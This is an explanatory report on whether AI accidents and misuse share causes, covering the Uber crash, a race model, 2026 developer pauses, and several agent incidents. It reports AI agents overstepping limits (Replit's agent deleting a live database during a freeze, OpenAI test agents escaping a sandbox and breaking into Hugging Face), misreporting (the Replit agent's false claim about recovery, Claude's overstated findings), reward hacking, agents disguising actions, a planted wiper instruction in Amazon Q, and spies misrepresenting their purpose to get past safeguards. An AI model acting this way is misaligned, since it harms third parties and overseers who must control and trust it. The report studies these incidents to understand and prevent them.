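The car was a Volvo whose own emergency braking system was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

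Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right that the car detected the pedestrian and that Uber had limited its emergency braking, but by the time Uber's system recognised the emergency, it could not have prevented the crash by braking. Uber had technical reasons for the limit, though the pressure Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe may also have played a part. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause (she had been streaming a television show on her phone) and traced Uber's contribution to an "inadequate safety culture". Its clearest evidence that Uber put growth ahead of care is a change in staffing. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which it said allowed it to run more test cars. The company also had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager.

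### One budget for both kinds of care

The vendor of the accountants' assistant faces similar choices. The engineers who could stop the assistant from deleting the wrong folder or obeying hidden text could instead build features customers have asked for. Millions of test runs use computing power that could train the next model or serve paying users.

Suppose the vendor has 10 engineers and 12 weeks before launch, or 120 engineer-weeks. It plans to spend 80 on features, 20 on testing for failures and 20 on hardening the assistant against attackers. Then a competitor announces a rival product, and the managers bring the launch forward by four weeks, which leaves 80 engineer-weeks. If they keep every feature, they have no time for either kind of safety work. Even if they cut feature work by a quarter, only 20 engineer-weeks remain for testing and hardening, half of what they had planned.

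Safeguards also make a product more annoying, as Uber's worry about false alarms illustrates. A brake sensitive enough to catch a rare danger will sometimes stop the car unnecessarily. A filter strict enough to stop a poisoner will turn away some chemistry students, and an assistant that asks before every deletion slows everybody down. Customers notice these annoyances every day but rarely notice the accidents or attacks that safeguards prevent. Managers who compare their product with a rival's over a few weeks will therefore see mostly a safeguard's drawbacks, whether it prevents accidents or misuse.

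Companies that agree about the danger still don't all slow down, because each company's best choice depends on what the others do.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this dependence mathematically. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. It then chooses its level of precaution $s$, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's $s$ is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

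Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is *enmity*. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range $\mu$ determines how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

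Take two teams with $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, where neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both set their precautions at 0.5, each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its precautions by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.5, because the AI works half the time, and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster rises by 0.01, which takes away 0.005. These cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its precautions. If both had started at 0.8, the same cut would have added 0.008 and taken away only 0.005, so both teams would have kept cutting.

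In general, the gain and the loss balance when $se/\mu=1/n$, which gives

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

whenever that is below 1, and full precautions otherwise. The two teams in the example face a 50% chance of disaster, and each can expect a value of 0.25. If both had taken full precautions, each would still have won half the time, and the expected value would have been 0.5. Both teams can see this, and each still does better by cutting if the other doesn't.

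Teams may instead know how capable they are. If each knows only its own capability $x$, its precautions in equilibrium are $x/(en-e+1)$, up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, $\Delta$. The second team can overtake only by dropping its precautions more than $\Delta$ below the leader's. The leader takes precautions of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, because the second team then has no reason to overtake. With $e=1$, a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes only a fifth of full precautions.

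With $\mu=1$, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger here, because a team that seldom wins has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities increases it, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to cut corners. When skill matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams can reduce the danger. With $\mu=5$, enmity of 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because the winner of a larger field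 is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

This gives some support to developers who keep quiet about how far ahead they are. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and agreements are one of the remedies they propose. They also suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or adopt common aims.

### What the model leaves out

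The model uses a single number for precautions, so it can't describe a company that tests carefully for accidents but neglects defenses against attackers. It shows how competition could reduce both kinds of care, but it assumes they decline together.

It also has no outside attackers. Only the winner's precautions count, whereas a criminal can choose among all the products on sale and will prefer the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose five companies each have an 80% chance of releasing a model that a certain criminal can't exploit, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of the five models is open to him is

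$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%.$$

A company that loses the race can therefore still add to misuse risk, and one very careful company can do little about it.

The model also assumes that precautions never win customers. An accountancy firm might well pay more for an assistant that had never lost a client's records. Suppose a team regained half of the speed it lost to precautions as sales, so that its score was $c-s/2$. In the example with two teams, $\mu=1$ and enmity of 1, both would then choose full precautions. This is the best argument against assuming that competition reduces safety. But it depends on customers being able to tell a careful company from one that merely advertises care, which is hard when failures are rare and the company holds most of the test results.

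The model is too optimistic in assuming that each team counts a disaster as a total loss. When Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, the harm fell mostly on someone outside the company. A company that expects other people to bear part of the harm has less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

### Work put off until later

After the crash, Uber's engineers solved the radar problem by changing their radars' frequency and working with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. Uber's and Volvo's systems could then run together. Programmers call work put off like this *technical debt*, because the shortcut saves time now but creates more work later.

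Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies of such shortcuts. They found 31 types, sorted them by cause into seven classes, including data, design, documentation and testing, and linked them to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. One type is the *undeclared consumer*, a program that uses a model's output without the model's developers knowing. If the vendor changed how its assistant labels old files, an undeclared program that deletes files with that label might start deleting live records. An attacker who knew that the program relied on the labels might be able to cause the same loss by influencing them.

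Tukur and colleagues argue that weak safety mechanisms can expose a system to attack and that a security breach can make it behave unsafely, yet most earlier studies treated the two kinds of debt separately. The team counted 12 vulnerabilities and six hazards in the research literature, but these counts don't show that debt causes twice as many attacks as accidents, because they reflect what researchers chose to write about. The review also can't show how much of the debt comes from competition, since programmers with no rivals leave work unfinished too.

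Technical debt explains why a short rush can have lasting effects. If a vendor launches an AI assistant that deletes files without requiring confirmation, customers will build their routines around it. Adding a confirmation step a year later means changing those routines as well as the software, and by then the engineers will have another launch to work on.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic addressed the race in its 2023 safety policy by committing to limits in advance. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, which could have meant pausing while its competitors carried on. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company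 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That condition resembles the race model, in which the leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The model also provides the best defence of the change. If one of the two teams in the example took full precautions while the other stayed at 0.5, the careful team would win only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 50% to about 44%. A company that believes its rivals are less careful can conclude that pausing alone achieves little. But every company can reason this way, and the one in the lead is the most able to act differently.

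OpenAI did pause work on its models more than once. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story recounted by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model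 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic also reassigned engineers, which allowed more care in one area but left fewer people for others. It halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities after some of the models had broken into real organisations during such tests. Stopping the tests made another accident less likely, but it also meant Anthropic learned less about what a criminal could do with the models.

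These decisions suggest that competition doesn't always override caution. Weeks of lost training are expensive, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before the public had used the model. But the pauses were short or partial, and most followed an incident that outsiders already knew about or soon would. Anthropic evidently kept progressing while some environments were paused, since METR estimated that the company had roughly doubled its pace.

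Some employees doubt that the pauses went far enough. In November, Business Standard summarised an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some thought the companies might have to restrict access to these models, and others questioned whether to train more capable ones until safety methods improve. This second-hand account relies on unnamed sources, so we can't tell from it how widespread these doubts are. If the account is accurate, some employees see the danger clearly and are still building the models.

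### A reputation for safety goes on sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement says that Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also says the company uses its safety image to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who has long warned about AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants AI built as fast as possible.

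Anthropic's own documents give some support to the charge that it is racing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's stock filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, which could give it an advantage over competitors. Mint puts the share sale at $81.3 billion, so investors evidently did not see its reputation for safety as a handicap. Exame points out that the statement criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. Some signatories have founded or work for other AI companies, so they have an interest in the outcome, although the statement also says that Anthropic's rivals are racing.

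Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). A week later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to a related criticism from executives at OpenAI and Meta that Anthropic was too willing to hand decisions to AI. Business Standard reports that he called the allegation "absurd" and accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He also said people may need to restrict the autonomy of some systems, including those that help develop more capable versions of themselves. That partly addresses the signatories' main worry, but it doesn't answer the charge that the company weakened its pledges.

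Each side accused the other of using safety as advertising, which suggests that the reward the race model leaves out is real. But investors and customers can see a pledge or a post on X much more easily than the number of weeks a company spent on testing, so the reward may go to whoever sounds most careful. Anthropic does have other checks. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance profit against a public mission, and an independent trust can elect most of the board even after the share sale. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) nevertheless describes the company as losing allies who helped build it.

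The events of 2026 fit a view between the two extremes. Competition weakened a promise to pause before anything went wrong, but visible incidents did make companies pause for a time. Pausing in response to visible incidents probably protects people better from accidents than from misuse. A developer whose agent breaks into another company has a clear reason to pause training, but a criminal who gets useful help from a model will try to hide it, so the developer may never learn of a reason to pause.

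Even with accidents, a developer that waits for an incident before adding safeguards acts too late to prevent the first one. Uber stopped its road tests the day after the Tempe crash and resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles an hour. By then it had put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency brake switched on and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. Uber could probably have made most of these changes before the March 2018 crash.

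## What do the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about shared causes?

The Tempe crash involved no attacker. But in 2025 and 2026, AI agents caused accidents that closely resemble attacks people made with similar software, so we can compare the accidents and attacks to see which causes they share.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect at least one shared cause. The paper discusses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even well-funded terrorists would find it hard to cause that much harm, so a model could do so only if it had some dangerous capability, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people or helping to make weapons. The capability would then lead to harm either because a person misused it or because the model was misaligned and used it harmfully by itself.

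### Capability as a common factor

We can write the argument as a product. Let $c$ be the chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability. If it does, let $u$ be the chance that someone uses it to do serious harm, and $a$ the chance that the model does serious harm with it unasked. Then

$$\text{misuse risk}=c\times u,\qquad\text{accident risk}=c\times a.$$

Suppose $c$ is 50%, $u$ is 4% and $a$ is 1%. Then misuse risk is 2% and accident risk is 0.5%. If the next model is certain to have the capability, both risks double, to 4% and 1%. If the company then halves $u$ with better filters on customers' requests, misuse risk falls back to 2% while accident risk stays at 1%.

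Testers who measure $c$ therefore learn something about both risks without guessing who will direct the model. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. They also propose testing the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to apply its capabilities harmfully. This second test covers part of misuse too, because it includes whether the model resists malicious users.

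The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it ignores that $u$ and $a$ can change when $c$ does. A model that hacks well will attract more criminals, and its developer may guard it more closely, so sharing a factor doesn't guarantee that the two risks rise together. Second, the formula leaves out what the model can reach. A model that could break into a bank can't do it from a computer with no network connection. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents, makes the related criticism that the evaluations that followed Shevlane and colleagues' proposal examine isolated capabilities in scenarios that researchers designed. In an incident, the agent's permissions and the company's monitoring also matter.

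Shevlane and colleagues also set aside harm from models that do important work incompetently, and their list of dangerous capabilities omits common skills such as browsing the internet. The first pair of incidents required no capability more unusual than deleting data.

### Two agents that could delete too much

Replit sells a service that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a business for software founders, was testing it for 12 days. He had told Replit's agent to make no more changes. The agent then deleted his live production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2025), a blog post by the software vendor Codenotary.

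No attacker was involved. According to SaaStr, a set of database queries came back empty, which triggered the agent to run destructive commands. The agent had direct access to live data while developing the software because development and live use shared one database. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code, but the agent continued.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause. This agent was wrong even about whether the database could be restored. It told Lemkin that he could not restore it, but he then recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the service had backups and a one-click restore. The Stack therefore dismissed the affair as a social media storm and blamed Lemkin for believing the agent. That is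 a fair judgment of the size of the loss, but it does not excuse a product that let an agent erase live data during a freeze, and Masad himself called the deletion "unacceptable".

Replit responded by separating the two databases automatically. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the published software uses another one. Unlike Lemkin's eleven warnings, this separation doesn't depend on the agent's obedience, so it would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did.

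The same month, someone planted a hostile instruction in Amazon Q, a coding assistant that programmers install in their editor. The attacker had obtained an access token that allowed changes to the assistant's public code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the instruction in version 1.84.0. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes commands intended to delete users' files and cloud resources.

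Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), found that the planted code had reached users but a syntax error had stopped it from running, so nobody lost anything. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. According to SC Media, the attacker told the news site 404 Media that the wiper was defective on purpose, as a warning to Amazon about its "security theater". Whether or not the defect was deliberate, Amazon's customers were safe because of a fault in the attack, and customers can't rely on attacks having such faults.

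Both incidents depended on software that could delete things its users cared about without a person confirming the deletion, so limits on deletion would have helped in both. The attacker needed a second weakness, a release process that passed on a stranger's code. A proper review of that code would have stopped the attack but made no difference in the Replit case. Replit's remedy protects live data but not a programmer's own files, so it would not have saved every victim of a working wiper.

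### The same command from the wrong person

A filter for dangerous commands works badly against both kinds of deletion, as Siu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. Their example is a command to delete a file with a certain number. The agent should comply if the file's owner gives the command, but not if the same words come from a document the agent happens to be reading. A filter that checks only the words must either block the owner's command or allow the attacker's.

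One of the researchers went through all 45 attack tasks in two standard tests of prompt injection and came up with an innocent situation for each. Sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address, for example, could be part of a visa application. One person's invented examples don't measure how common the innocent versions are, but they do show that the action alone isn't enough to identify an attack.

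Siu and colleagues would instead have an agent's overseers ask four questions at every step:

- Did the command come from someone with the authority to give it?
- Is the agent's overall objective one that such a person approved?
- Does this particular action serve that objective?
- May the information involved be used for this purpose?

The planted instruction in Amazon Q fails the first question because no user had asked for a wipe. Replit's agent fails the third because, although it was working for the right person on an approved project, it took a step that the project didn't call for and the user had forbidden. A check on the source of commands would therefore have caught the Amazon Q attack but not the Replit accident.

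These questions are also hard to answer automatically. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) concede in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, a longer paper from the same group, that doing so would require inferring from inside a neural network which input caused an action, and that perfect methods for this may not exist. Limiting the agent's permissions avoids this difficulty. A database that the agent can't reach is safe from both the agent's mistakes and attackers who manipulate it, and nobody has to determine which of the two is behind an action.

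### Spies who delegated the work

The second pair of incidents did require a capability on Shevlane and colleagues' list. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

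The human operators chose the targets, approved the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested the stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

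The operators ordered the attack deliberately, and two weaknesses made it effective. The victims' systems had vulnerabilities, as most systems do, and Claude's safety training failed to prevent the misuse because the operators misrepresented the purpose of the work. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. The company banned the accounts as it found them, over about ten days, and warned the organisations affected. Earlier detection would have prevented some of the intrusions, and better checks on customers' identities or repairs to the victims' systems might have done so too.

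Most of the tools were ordinary security programs that anyone can download. Claude supplied the labour of running them and interpreting the results. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale.

Claude also gave the spies unreliable results. It overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The spies had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. The same fault would harm honest customers, who might act on an invented result. A developer who fixed it would reduce accidents but also make the model more useful to spies.

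Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which named no victims and could see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic has reasons to play down the failure of its safeguards, and perhaps also to advertise how capable its model is. The 80% to 90% figure is an estimate that depends on what counts as a unit of work.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

Ten months later, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and on an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work in groups.

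OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces much of the trouble to tasks that may have had no solution. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

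$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

When agents couldn't finish the task honestly, they looked for a way to cheat. While looking, they came across a server that supplied them all with software, and they began leaving messages there.

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

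The agents got out of the sandbox, found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain more access. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

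OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat by finding the solutions there, which is a form of reward hacking. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded instead that the agents already had an illegitimate way to produce correct answers. The agents expected the automatic scorer to reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never included that check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they had, without the attack.

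In neither version did the agents want to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents' instructions limited them to the specified vulnerability, and Wijk and colleagues found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined because it seemed useful to the group. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

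The incident was an accident as this report uses the term, because no one, including OpenAI, intended it. It resembles the price-list burglary described earlier, but with several hundred burglars.

### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI had many chances to prevent the break-in. On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't complete its task tried and failed to compromise the shared server. Within days, agents were leaving messages for each other. On 26 May some of them reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden access.

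On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the server, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found, told the server's maker about the vulnerability on 6 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out within about two days.

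Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to notice some warning signs and to act on others. OpenAI says that incident responders didn't realise in early July how significant the messages between agents were. It also acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security.

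Stopping the tests on 27 June, or running them in a sandbox with several independent barriers, would have prevented the July attack, at least in the form it took. OpenAI has since begun to build such a sandbox. Removing the impossible tasks would have removed most of the agents' reason to look outside the sandbox. OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that customers' agents run with reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its earlier level.

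That last result should be treated with caution, because OpenAI was assessing its own products against an incident it already understood. In the espionage campaign, by comparison, the commercial safeguards were on, and they delayed the spies but didn't stop them in time. Restoring ordinary safeguards would probably do more against a repeat of the Hugging Face incident than against another campaign like GTG-1002's, because a stray agent poses an average-case risk, while a determined spy poses a worst-case one.

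### What the two break-ins had in common

To Hugging Face, the incident looked like an ordinary attack. The company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruders had taken any of its data. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had defended itself as it would have against a criminal, by cutting off access and changing passwords.

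A criminal could have used the same exposed credentials and the same flaws in Hugging Face's servers. Weaknesses in the victims' systems therefore helped cause both break-ins, and repairing them protects against both spies and stray AI agents.

A less obvious similarity is how the work was organised. In the espionage campaign, a few people gave the orders and many copies of Claude carried them out. At OpenAI, some agents took over the role of giving orders. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about 10% of assignments on the message board during the periods when it was active, and that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point worked on tasks that originated with it. Agents that had little left to gain from their own task agreed to risky experiments to benefit the others.

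None of these coordinators had any authority over the others. The agents may have treated the assignments as instructions, and one researcher suggested that training in teamwork had taught them to, although Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this. If the agents did treat the assignments as instructions, they had a flaw like that of the accountants' assistant, which obeys whatever text it reads. An outsider who found a way to post on the message board might then have been able to direct hundreds of agents skilled at hacking, though there is no sign that anyone did.

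OpenAI expects attackers to copy the method and predicts in its report that criminals' versions will be more sophisticated than the July incident. It warns organisations to prepare for groups of agents that work without continuous human direction. Comparing the two incidents gives some support to this view. In 2025 Claude's false claims slowed the spies down, while in 2026 the agents tested credentials, confirmed that they worked and passed them on. However, different companies made the models, the 2025 operation had human supervisors, and the 2026 incident involved far more agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much AI improved in those ten months.

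OpenAI's tests were meant to help limit misuse, but running them removed a protection against accidents. To measure what a criminal could do with the models, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards against criminal use, which would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions too. That left only the sandbox to prevent an accident.

### Who investigated, and what they could see

Most of what is known about the July incident comes from OpenAI, but it is the best examined of these incidents because Wijk and colleagues investigated it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the team had AI agents read most of them.

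GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, read the records. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often took the point of view of the agents it was analysing. They did not catch it lying, but aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. In about 7% of the records, the agents had also disguised some of their actions, in what seem to have been small experiments.

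OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI also gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators say they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

The largest gap concerns causes. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, as well as the safeguards and the events of May. OpenAI's claims about these subjects rest on its own review of its own records. In that review, OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded the model for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that the probing became more frequent during training. This finding fits the experiments on reward hacking, and it is more credible because it is unflattering to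 the company that published it. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to examine such questions, including whether a developer's planned remedies address the root cause.

### More accidents from hacking tests

Hugging Face was one of several organisations affected by somebody else's test. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in its cyber tests, across 10 of 122 runs. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes OpenAI's statement that incidents involving the Institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face incident in July.

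Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, and if the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. Even 4% is far too high for the behaviour to be a rare fluke in tests of this kind. But in these tests, the testers ask a model to attack something and give it the tools to do so. An accountancy firm's assistant has neither those instructions nor those tools, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often it would behave this way.

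These cases all point to inadequate isolation as a shared cause. An agent that is supposed to attack a dummy target can attack a real one if the barrier between them has a gap, whether an engineer carelessly left it there or the agent was clever enough to find it.

### Which causes were shared?

The table compares the four main incidents. A cause is "shared" if it contributed to at least one accident and one attack, or would have if the attack had worked.

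| Cause | Replit (accident) | Amazon Q (attack) | GTG-1002 (attack) | Hugging Face (accident) | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Deleting data | Deleting data | Hacking | Hacking | Yes |
| Permissions | Agent could erase live data | Wiper aimed at users' files and cloud resources | Stolen credentials opened more systems | Exposed credentials opened more systems | Yes |
| Isolation | Development and live data were together | Never tested, because the wiper failed | Not a cause: spies connected Claude to the targets | Sandbox failed | Not shown |
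| Safeguards switched off | None reported | None reported | No: they were on, and the spies got past them | Yes, for the test | No |
| Intent to harm | No | Yes, though the attacker called it a warning | Yes | No | No |

The first row is weak evidence that growing capability caused these incidents. Capability was bound to appear in every column, since a model can't do what it is unable to do. We would need to know that weaker models in the same positions would have done no harm. That is likely for the hacking, since an agent has to be good at it to get into 41 workers. It is doubtful for the deletion, because a much older program could have emptied Lemkin's database with one command.

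Permissions are better evidence of a shared cause, because they could have been different. Replit changed them within days, and the new arrangement would have worked against either a mistaken agent or a hijacked one. Isolation might also be evidence, since a sandbox confines both kinds of agent. But neither of these attacks tested that, and a sandbox at Anthropic would not have stopped customers who had paid for an agent that could use the internet.

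Four incidents can't show how often accidents and attacks share a cause, and these four were chosen because they make good pairs. The thefts of model parameters and the wrongly rounded tax returns discussed earlier would get a "No" in the last column. The accidental break-ins also all happened in tests where the developers had asked for hacking and reduced the safeguards, so they don't show whether agents in ordinary use would do the same. Companies have a stronger motive to stay silent about such break-ins when customers are involved.

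The incidents differ most clearly in intent, which affects what remedies work. The agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face because they had impossible tasks and a mistaken idea of how the scorer worked. OpenAI could remove that motive by correcting the test. The group GTG-1002 wanted other people's secrets, and no improvement to Claude's tasks or training scores would have changed that. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the group could open new ones or use its methods with another company's model.

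## Do accidents and misuse in fact rise together as models improve?

Four incidents chosen for their similarity can't show a trend, but tests of successive models might, because if accidents and misuse share causes, a change in one of those causes should affect both.

If greater capability raises both risks, a model that is better at hacking should be able to do more damage both by mistake and when a criminal uses it. New abilities that regularly helped criminals without making accidents worse would count against this claim. If the same flaws contribute to both risks, a model that misbehaves less often when nobody is attacking it should usually be harder to attack as well. A series of models in which one kind of failure kept getting rarer while the other became more common would be evidence against that.

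Accident risk and misuse risk could share a cause and still both fall, because developers fix flaws as well as add capabilities. But the claim that they share a cause becomes impossible to test if its supporters count every joint rise or fall as confirmation and explain away every divergence.

### Error rate, harm and number of tasks

People who disagree about whether AI is getting safer are often measuring different things. One may mean how often a model goes wrong per task, another how much harm follows when it does, and a third how many tasks people give it. The total depends on all of them:

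$$\text{expected harm}=N\times e\times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $e$ is the share that go wrong and $h$ is the average harm when one does.

Suppose the accountants' assistant makes a damaging mistake in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, and customers run a million tasks a month, which leads to 2,000 mistakes. The next version makes half as many mistakes per task, so customers use it more. They now run 10 million tasks a month, which leads to 10,000 mistakes. A firm that uses the assistant as much as before is half as likely to lose its records, but the vendor's insurer sees five times as many claims. If the vendor also lets the new version make payments, and the average mistake costs $200 instead of $100, the monthly loss grows tenfold, from $200,000 to $2 million.

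The formula also works for misuse if $N$ counts hostile attempts and $e$ is the share that succeed. Most published safety tests measure $e$, and capability tests give some idea of $h$. Only the companies know $N$ accurately.

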